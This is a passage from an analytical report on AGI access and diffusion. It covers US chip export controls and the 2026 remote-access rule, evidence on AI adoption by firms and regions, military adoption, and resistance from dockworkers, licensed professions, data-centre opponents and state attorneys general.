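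The letter also cited a narrow legal basis for such a wide order. One of the two provisions concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, so it gives little support for excluding a Canadian paralegal. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the controls, which made the case much less urgent.

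These arguments make the government's position look weak, but Anthropic still obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation quicker. A lawsuit can take years, while a frontier model may be obsolete in months. The power to exclude foreigners from a hosted AGI could therefore depend more on how much its developer needs the government's goodwill than on how a court would eventually rule.

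### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Chips are much easier to withhold than information. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print extremely fine patterns. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies dominate the market for it. Anyone trying to replace this supply chain would have to reproduce several of the hardest industrial processes in the world.

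The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because its rules extend to certain foreign products made with American technology. Officials can also count chips, at least roughly, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. A chip can move to a new owner, but it can't be copied like a file of model weights.

A shortage of chips delays the training of new models and limits how much work existing ones can do. For AGI, the second effect might matter more, because it applies even to a country that has stolen or downloaded the weights.

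### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, including the H800, that had slower links. A revised rule in October 2023 dropped the test of link speed and so covered the H800, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about two thousand H800s.

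Chinese buyers could still go through other countries. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost everywhere. Close allies could have bought freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained largely shut out. The rule would also have controlled closed models' weights. Industry and several allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

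The administration then blocked sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer. In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the considerably faster H200. Despite this loosening, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter control.

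The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to supercomputing took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap that had existed in the export controls from the start: a Chinese company couldn't import the best chips, but it could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS's old opinions on cloud computing allowed this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments.

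The new rule applies to the sale or transfer of the chip itself, which avoids the question of whether renting out a chip is an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An owner who bought chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese ones may also need a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

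"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the limit is about 750 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold for a very large model in Beijing's draft.

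The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres. This arrangement would be awkward for training, where all the chips must constantly exchange results, but much better for answering customers, whose requests can be processed separately. So the rule probably restricts Chinese companies' training abroad more than their sales of hosted access.

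The November rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights. Washington thus has detailed published rules on who may buy or rent chips, but handles access to models mostly through private letters, requests and voluntary reviews.

### Do the controls hold China back?

Some of the best evidence that export controls on chips hold back Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all its overseas Nvidia chips. Developers have some reason to exaggerate, since complaints might help weaken the rules. But a company that is raising money usually doesn't want to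 say that its next product will be late.

American developers have the opposite interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. The controls hold back Anthropic's competitors, so his support is weaker evidence than the Chinese complaints.

However, after four years of controls, the best Chinese models have stayed within about ten months of the frontier, even on the tests that show the largest gap, so critics could fairly ask what the controls have achieved.

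The shortage of compute alone would suggest a longer lag. Luong's two estimates for investment in 2025 put American spending at between 3.6 and 9 times China's. If training costs fall fourfold a year, differences of that size would mean lags of about 11 to 19 months. This comparison is very rough because the investment figures cover more than frontier training, but Chinese developers have evidently made up some of the difference through borrowed methods, distillation and rented chips. Spending inside China doesn't include the rented chips.

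Smuggling adds to the supply of chips. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious training run but far fewer than the largest American developers have. The real total must be higher, because prosecutors know only about the networks they catch, but nobody outside the trade knows by how much.

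Chinese-made chips could eventually make the controls irrelevant. Huawei sells AI chips, and the state pushes developers to use them. But China's chip factories have no extreme ultraviolet machines, because the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell them there, and working around this with older machines takes longer and ruins more chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while keeping Huawei's for running the model. That was more than a year ago, and both the chips and their software have had time to improve. The controls give Chinese companies a much stronger reason to persist with Chinese chips, which is the main long-term argument against the policy.

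The evidence so far comes from a period when Chinese companies could legally avoid the controls by renting chips. Moonshot rents Nvidia chips, so its present lag doesn't show how far behind it would be without them. If BIS enforces the February deadline, the lags measured later in 2027 should be more informative, although the simultaneous crackdown on distillation will make the effect of the chip controls harder to isolate.

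The November rule also affects countries that are not its target. Citing the risk that chips will end up in China, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company that wants to build its own AI data centre therefore needs US approval to get the chips. A qualifying American cloud company can build one in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale, and rent the chips to Malaysians. Malaysia gets the compute either way, but in the second case an American company controls it.

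## Adoption inside an economy

A bank that has access to an AGI and can afford it still has to prepare before the AGI can do much of the bank's work. Someone has to connect the system to the bank's records, some of which exist only in old databases, and write down what only employees know. Managers have to decide which loans it may approve, who checks them and who is responsible for a bad one. Until then, the bank will probably use its AGI for little more than drafting emails.

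The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts start, others copy them and use grows quickly, then growth levels off once nearly everyone who wants the technology has it. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

*share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*

where *K* is the share that eventually adopts, *r* is the speed and *m* is the date when use reaches half of *K*. Curves with very different ceilings look almost alike in the first few years, so early figures can't show whether a technology will end up in a quarter of firms or in all of them.

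Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries can use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and it leads people to invent other things that depend on it. Steam power, electricity and computers qualify. Firms get most of the benefit only after making complementary changes, such as training staff, putting data into usable form and reorganising work. Those changes often cost more than the technology.

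### Factory electrification, 1882 to 1929

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Builders stacked factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The whole system turned even when workers needed only one machine. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. At first, factory owners who switched to electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but people worked much as before.

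The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required, in a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, a little over half by about 1920, and over three-quarters by 1929. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of small motors could statistically account for roughly half the increase.

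Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. They had already paid for their steam plants, electricity from utilities didn't become much cheaper until the 1910s, and few engineers knew how to design factories for electric power.

Productivity can even seem to fall at first. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning the work, its measured output per worker drops by about 5%. If the redesign took two years and then raised output by 15%, data from the first two years would show only the drop. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It makes weak early productivity figures hard to interpret, because a useless technology would produce them too.

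### Trying AI and depending on it

The US Census Bureau's business survey samples about 1.2 million firms and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses additional questions that the bureau asked from November 2025. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those surveyed, and firms that didn't answer may use AI differently. In this sample, 18% of firms used AI, and they employed 32% of workers.

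Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped workers with their tasks. Firms rarely cut jobs because of AI, though Bonney and colleagues found that cuts were more common among firms that used it in more functions.

Workers report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some employees use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't adopted one. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this use "widespread but shallow" because it occurs in many occupations and tasks, but fewer than half of workers in most of them have taken it up. People doing very similar jobs with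 access to the same products make different choices, so lack of access can't be the main reason the rest don't use it.

| What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person aged 15 to 64 anywhere used generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% |
| An American worker used generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| An American firm used AI in any function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
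| An American firm used AI in at least four functions | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 8% |
| An American firm cut jobs because of AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 2% |

None of these figures measures how many firms would have to stop work if they lost access to AI. The closest substitute is the number of functions in which firms use AI, and it suggests that far fewer firms depend on AI than have tried it.

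Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, use hardly changed between December and May. The information sector had the highest rate, at 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance at 33.9%, while manufacturing and retail had lower rates. A large firm can spread the cost of reorganising over many employees, and office work needs fewer new machines than factory work.

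The overall share is rising, though. TechInformed, citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026. If use follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 18% to 21% in about five months gives a speed *r* of roughly 0.46 a year, against about 0.15 for factory electrification between 1899 and 1920. At that speed, half of American firms would use AI by about 2029, and 90% by about 2034. If the later share were 20% instead of 21%, the halfway point would move to the end of 2030. The comparison also overstates AI's speed relative to electrification, because the electrification figure measures the share of factory power that was electric, while a firm counts as an AI user even if it used AI for one small job.

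### Regions that catch up, and regions that don't

Anthropic's Economic Index measures use of the Claude models. It divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use and Denmark's 2.1 is about twice that. In the index's January edition, Anthropic (2026) compared August with November 2025 and found that use was converging across American states. Each state's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, shrank by almost a quarter in three months. At that rate, half of the remaining gap would close in about eight months, whereas halving the gap took about 17 years for important twentieth-century technologies.

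This estimate relies on a single three-month change. Random error in the August figures would also look like convergence, since a state that scored high by chance would tend to fall back. Inequality between states fell too, which random error alone wouldn't explain, so some of the convergence is probably real. States with more computer and mathematical workers use Claude more, and this accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states.

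Countries showed no such convergence. Claude use per person closely follows national income, and the gaps between countries stayed about the same. Microsoft's broader figures, as reported by IT之家, show the gap between the Global North and the Global South widening. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South. Use can still rise quickly in richer countries, as in South Korea, where it went from 37.1% to 40.6% in one quarter.

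According to Microsoft, worldwide use grew by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter but only about 1 point in the second. On a logistic curve with a high ceiling, growth should still be accelerating at this stage. One quarter's slowdown could easily be noise, but the ceiling for today's products may also be fairly low in countries where many people lack a good internet connection or do mainly physical work.

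### Could AGI do the adapting itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers based on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to use the tool. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. Lawyers still have to learn when they can trust the tool, and courts have to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

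In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between AI capability and its effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, so governments and firms get many chances to shape them. Ordinary caution is enough to slow adoption, especially in medicine or aviation, where a mistake can kill someone. Organised resistance can slow it further, but their argument doesn't depend on such resistance.

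Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Current models take a lot of work to fit into a company, but AGI could join as a remote worker. Companies already know how to set up an account for a remote employee, assign a manager and explain the job. An AGI could read the company's documents, ask colleagues for missing information and start work without the company having to reorganize. It could also clean up messy databases. Aschenbrenner thinks such systems might arrive before firms have finished integrating earlier models, so that the economic effects come quite suddenly.

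The electrification story is weaker evidence against this argument than it first seems, because an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, while an AGI could do much of the design, programming and staff training. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the steps an AGI can't complete alone. It can prepare a plan for automated lending, but the bank's directors still have to approve it and the regulator has to allow it. How long this takes depends partly on competition. If a new bank with ten employees and an AGI can offer much cheaper loans, the old banks may lose their customers before they decide, and adoption would be fast even though few existing institutions had changed.

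If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms that reorganise should gain much more than firms that only buy access to AI, and that gap should stay about the same as models improve. If Aschenbrenner is right, each generation of models should need less reorganisation than the last, and a firm that starts late should be able to catch up without reorganising. People should also spend less time supervising each hour of AI work.

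Some results from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much effort this took.

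Anthropic is a revealing case because its employees have access to the best models and management wants them to use these models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

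"An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If nothing else changed, infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, because the waiting would remain. Halving the waiting time without speeding up the agents would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Employees can get more hours of agent work by running several sessions at once, but then each person has more agents to answer. The share of sessions that employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

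The same company also provides some evidence for Aschenbrenner. Agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026, and five months later there were six times as many. Software engineers' code contributions rose fivefold in six months. A team that wrote short pieces of text for Anthropic's website handed that work to AI in the spring and moved on to testing and instructing models. Factories took decades to make comparable changes. But Anthropic is a young software company with many employees who build AI, so a hospital would presumably take much longer.

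How much work people delegate to AI also depends on the product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares its chat products with Claude Code, which works more independently. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session took one request. The difference in delegation persisted when both products used the same model. This result fits the view that innovation is a separate step from invention, but it also suggests that a better product can remove much of the supervision quite quickly.

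In the June report's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do less of their job than beginners thought it could do of theirs. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. An AGI would have good judgement more or less by definition, but it would still have to learn the situation, and much of what experienced staff know isn't in any document.

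Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about current models. But Aschenbrenner's claim is about systems that can do a whole job, and models that need an answer from a manager every few minutes aren't a real test of it. If the claim is right, the time models spend waiting for those answers should fall sharply as they improve. If it stays high, the bottleneck is probably people's reluctance to hand over decisions.

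### Does the inventor or the adopter gain most?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the great power that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of the book, describes the rival theory that a country rises by dominating a few new "leading" industries before anyone else.

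Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. He told ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain's lead in the first came from the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through its whole economy, though cotton textiles usually get the credit. In the late nineteenth century, the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and became the leading economy, even though Germany led in chemicals. A century later, the United States used computers more widely than Japan, which had looked set to overtake it by dominating consumer electronics and memory chips.

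The mechanism in all three cases is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, standards and professional bodies that produce many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. This is why a country with better technical colleges can outcompete the country with the best laboratory.

Three cases are weak evidence, because the countries differed in many other ways. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal. Japan's long stagnation followed the collapse of its stock and property markets, so slow adoption of computers probably explains only part of it. But the cases do show that dominating a new industry early isn't enough.

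The main objection is that AGI may reward its inventor more than earlier technologies did. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, yet rivals still acquired the machines and the people who could build them. The developer of a hosted AGI could block rivals' access much more effectively, at least until they built a comparable system. AGI could also supply the skills that Ding thinks are scarce. A country would then need fewer technical colleges and more compute, which the inventor's country is likely to have. The inventor might also use AGI to improve AGI, or turn early deployment into a lasting lead.

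How much this matters depends largely on whether Aschenbrenner is right or Narayanan and Kapoor are. If AGI can fit itself into a company, the inventor's country could spread it through its own economy before a follower had a copy. If people still have to reorganise their work around it, a follower that gets AGI a year later but adopts it twice as fast could well overtake the inventor's country.

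It is hard to say whether the United States or China is better placed by Ding's standard. The low American rank in Microsoft's figures is weak evidence, because the figures measure how many working-age adults use generative AI, and Ding cares about whether ordinary industries work differently. The Chinese figures are weaker still, because Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A comparison of the two countries therefore doesn't mean much yet.

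### Adoption by armed forces

Armed forces can also have a technology and fail to use it well. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains this by how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require organisations to change their habits favour newer or more flexible organisations, even if they are poorer.

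The aircraft carrier required a lot of both money and organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies went further in rebuilding their fleets around carriers, and few other navies followed. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to recruit and operate differently. Horowitz found that established groups with their own methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, while newer groups did.

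AI is harder to classify because it isn't one weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares it to the combustion engine or electricity. Ding and Allan Dafoe take up the comparison in *Engines of power*. They expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces late and in many areas at once. Part of that change would come through gains in the civilian economy, so a military backed by strong civilian industry would have an advantage.

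Cost might limit the military use of AGI less than it limits AGI's development, since commercial customers would pay for much of the training. A government would still need enough secure compute to run it. Organisational change looks harder. In a 2020 talk summarised by SMA, Horowitz said that the main obstacles to adopting military innovations are often organisational. An army could use AGI to write the same staff papers faster without upsetting anyone. It might gain much more by removing several layers of headquarters, but it would need the approval of officers who work in them.

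In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies could lead in AI while the US government adopts it slowly because of its bureaucracy, budgeting and relations with Congress. China might get the technology later but adopt it faster. This is speculation, and a Chinese army under close party control might be just as reluctant to let a machine make decisions.

Removing safeguards may not speed up adoption. A Carnegie Endowment report on the American military (2026) warns that gutting the Pentagon's capacity for testing could discourage adoption as well as endanger soldiers. Commanders have little reason to rely on a system in combat if nobody can tell them how often it goes wrong. The report recommends modernising the tests, recruiting technically skilled people into fighting units and quickly abandoning projects that fail.

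## The domestic politics of adoption

AGI could hurt other groups besides army officers. Workers whose whole job it can do would lose, and so would firms that sell scarce expertise and people who live next to data centres. The owners of AI and chip companies would gain, as would customers who get cheaper services and workers whose remaining tasks become more valuable. But people who lose from a technology can't always stop it. British handloom weavers rioted against power looms in the 1820s, but they had no vote and the government sent troops, so the looms spread.

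### When losers can block a technology

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gave the standard explanation of why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating a country's ports would cost 45,000 dockworkers $50,000 each and save 340 million consumers $10 each. Consumers would gain $3.4 billion and dockworkers would lose $2.25 billion, for a net gain of $1.15 billion. But a dockworker will strike over $50,000, while hardly anyone would write a letter over $10. Consumers also get the saving whether or not they campaign for it, so most leave the campaigning to others.

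In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that political losses matter more than economic ones in whether a new technology is blocked. People who only lose money from the technology often lack the power to stop it, and those in power have little reason to stop it unless they expect to lose power because of it. Acemoglu and Robinson use the example of railways. In 1850 the United States had over 14,000 kilometres of track and Russia had about 500.

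In simplified form, a ruler blocks a technology if

*(p₁ − p₀) × R > g*

where *p₁* is the chance of losing power if the technology spreads, *p₀* is the chance if it doesn't, *R* is the value of staying in power and *g* is the ruler's share of the economic gain. If the gain is 10 and power is worth 200, the ruler blocks anything that raises the chance of losing power by more than five percentage points.

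Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, find that rulers are most likely to block new technology when they face little competition but still feel threatened. A deeply entrenched ruler can let the technology spread without much risk. Blocking it is risky for a ruler with strong competitors, who may lose power by holding the economy back, and for one facing a foreign threat, who may lose a war. They use this to explain why landed aristocrats blocked industrialisation in Russia and Austria-Hungary, while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised. The theory is hard to test, since historians judge how secure rulers were partly by whether they survived. But it suggests that a government worried about a foreign rival's AGI would give domestic opponents less power to delay its own.

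### The port contract

American dockworkers had both concentrated losses and a way to impose costs on everyone else. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents them from Maine to Texas, and their employers bargain through the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). After their contract expired on 30 September 2024, the dockworkers went on strike for three days, their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. On 3 October the two sides agreed on wages and extended the contract to 15 January 2025 while they negotiated everything else, according to USMX.

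Talks broke down in November over automation. On 12 December President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and wrote that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it causes workers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Backs US Dockworkers Poised to Strike Over Automation* (2024). The employers also faced another strike. Economists expected it to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week, according to ABC News' *Longshoremen reach tentative agreement with ports, shippers, averting a potential strike*. The two sides settled in January, and the dockworkers ratified the contract in February. The contract raises base pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, Reuters reports.

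The contract's rules on technology, as published by USMX, last until 30 September 2030:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| AI or other automation for clerical work | Banned |
| New remotely operated cranes in the storage yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per machine while the terminal serves ships and trucks at once |
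| Other new technology that affects jobs | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing or an arbitrator decides |

If an audit finds that an employer has broken the technology rules, the employer pays $10,000 a day. The union can refuse to work if the employer won't acknowledge the violation.

The union can delay the adoption of technology that the contract doesn't ban, but can't veto it. An employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. A joint committee then gets 30 days, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearings end. The process can therefore take seven months plus the hearings. That delay matters little for a crane that will last decades, but a frontier AI model could be obsolete by then.

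The union's previous contract had already banned fully automated terminals, as S&P Global (2023) noted more than a year before the strike. The union kept that ban, and partial automation continued under both contracts. The Port of Virginia, for example, planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had, according to Labor Notes. Leicht's account, in which automation nearly arrived and the union stopped it, is therefore too simple.

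Unions have also accepted automation in exchange for compensation. West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automated terminals from 2008 in return for better benefits, according to their employers' *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (PMA, 2025). On the East Coast, shippers still pay dockworkers a royalty on container cargo, first negotiated in 1960 to make up for the jobs that containers eliminated. The companies that profit from AGI could in principle compensate the people who lose from it in the same way. But unlike a port's dockworkers, the graduates whom an accounting firm would have hired if it hadn't bought an AI system aren't on any list.

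### Which white-collar workers could do the same?

Leicht's prediction of many more groups like the longshoremen depends on the wealth, numbers and geographic spread of white-collar workers. Their wealth mostly helps them resist adoption, since they can pay for lawyers and lobbyists. But it also gives some of them less reason to resist, because they have savings to live on while they retrain or because they own shares in companies that profit from AI.

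Office workers' large numbers help them in elections but make them harder to organise, because one accountant's effort makes little difference among millions. Being spread out gives them some influence in every district, but they lack the dockworkers' main advantage, which is that a local strike is hard to work around. If every accountant in Chicago went on strike, clients could send their books to another city or to an AI system. Many office workers also expect to gain from using AI, so members of the same occupation may not agree on whether to resist it.

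Professional licences can give white-collar workers a way to block AI, because they make some work illegal for anyone else to do. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals can still use it for administrative tasks. Both chambers passed the law unanimously, and violators face fines of up to $10,000 (Washington Examiner, *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*, 2025). One of the state's aims was "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). By November 2026 Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also had bans (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026).

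Legislators also had a real safety concern, so the vote doesn't show how much the therapists' interests mattered. Licensing protects only the work that the state can see. Someone in Illinois can still talk to a general chatbot about their depression, and it is hard to imagine how the state would stop that.

The dockworkers' contract is one of the strictest union contracts on AI, because its ban on clerical automation covers office tasks such as timekeeping and cargo records. In 2025, video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital copies of them. Both groups control something that employers can't easily get elsewhere.

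State laws on automated decisions protect a wider range of workers but do less to preserve their jobs. California's "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026" would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely because of an automated system's output. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the result. No other state has such a ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The legislature had passed the bill by mid-September and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

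All these rules keep a person involved while letting AI do much of the surrounding work. They could protect many jobs for some years, but the person's part could shrink to reading a screen and signing. So far the evidence supports a narrower prediction than Leicht's. Workers who control a place, a likeness or a legal permission can resist effectively, but most office workers control none of these. If AGI threatened enough office workers at the same time, they could still use elections to win protections they can't win through strikes.

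### Neighbours, voters and attorneys general

Neighbours of data centres have blocked AI more successfully than anyone else so far. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports figures from CNBC and Ballotpedia showing that voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures, of which the side favouring restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

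Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the local ballot measures on data centres began as citizens' initiatives. Such votes tend to happen where opponents are already organised, so they don't represent the whole country. But 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

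Voters were probably objecting more to data centres than to AI. In a survey that Lundry cites, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harms from AI. In New Jersey, opinion on data centres nationally split 40% to 40%, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

Estimates of how much the issue changed votes depend on how pollsters word the question. The survey Lundry cites, which OpenAI paid for, split its sample at random. Pollsters asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. NBC's figure of 56% who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote is therefore probably too high.

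When a town bans a data centre, it mostly gets built somewhere else, but a state's ban could reduce the national supply of compute. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising to halt new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to impose restrictions hold about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity, according to Stanciuc. If restrictions slow construction on that scale, the main effect on adoption would be higher prices for everyone who uses AI.

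Polls about AI itself also show broad unease. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said the government should give high priority to protecting workers, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

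On 14 October the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of endangering children and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

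Leicht expected Democrats to lead a backlash, but seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media addiction, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A similar result against OpenAI could force it to change ChatGPT for all its American users, but wouldn't necessarily reduce their number.

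### Could one accident stall AGI?

Leicht's warning about accidents relies on the example of nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards, but annual orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. Electricity demand had been growing much more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made slow projects very expensive, and construction costs were already rising, partly because of new safety rules.

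The accident made recovery harder because regulators required more changes and opponents had a vivid example to cite. But utilities finished many of the reactors they had started. Between 1979 and 1990, the number of working reactors in the United States rose from about 70 to 112, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from about 11% to 19%.

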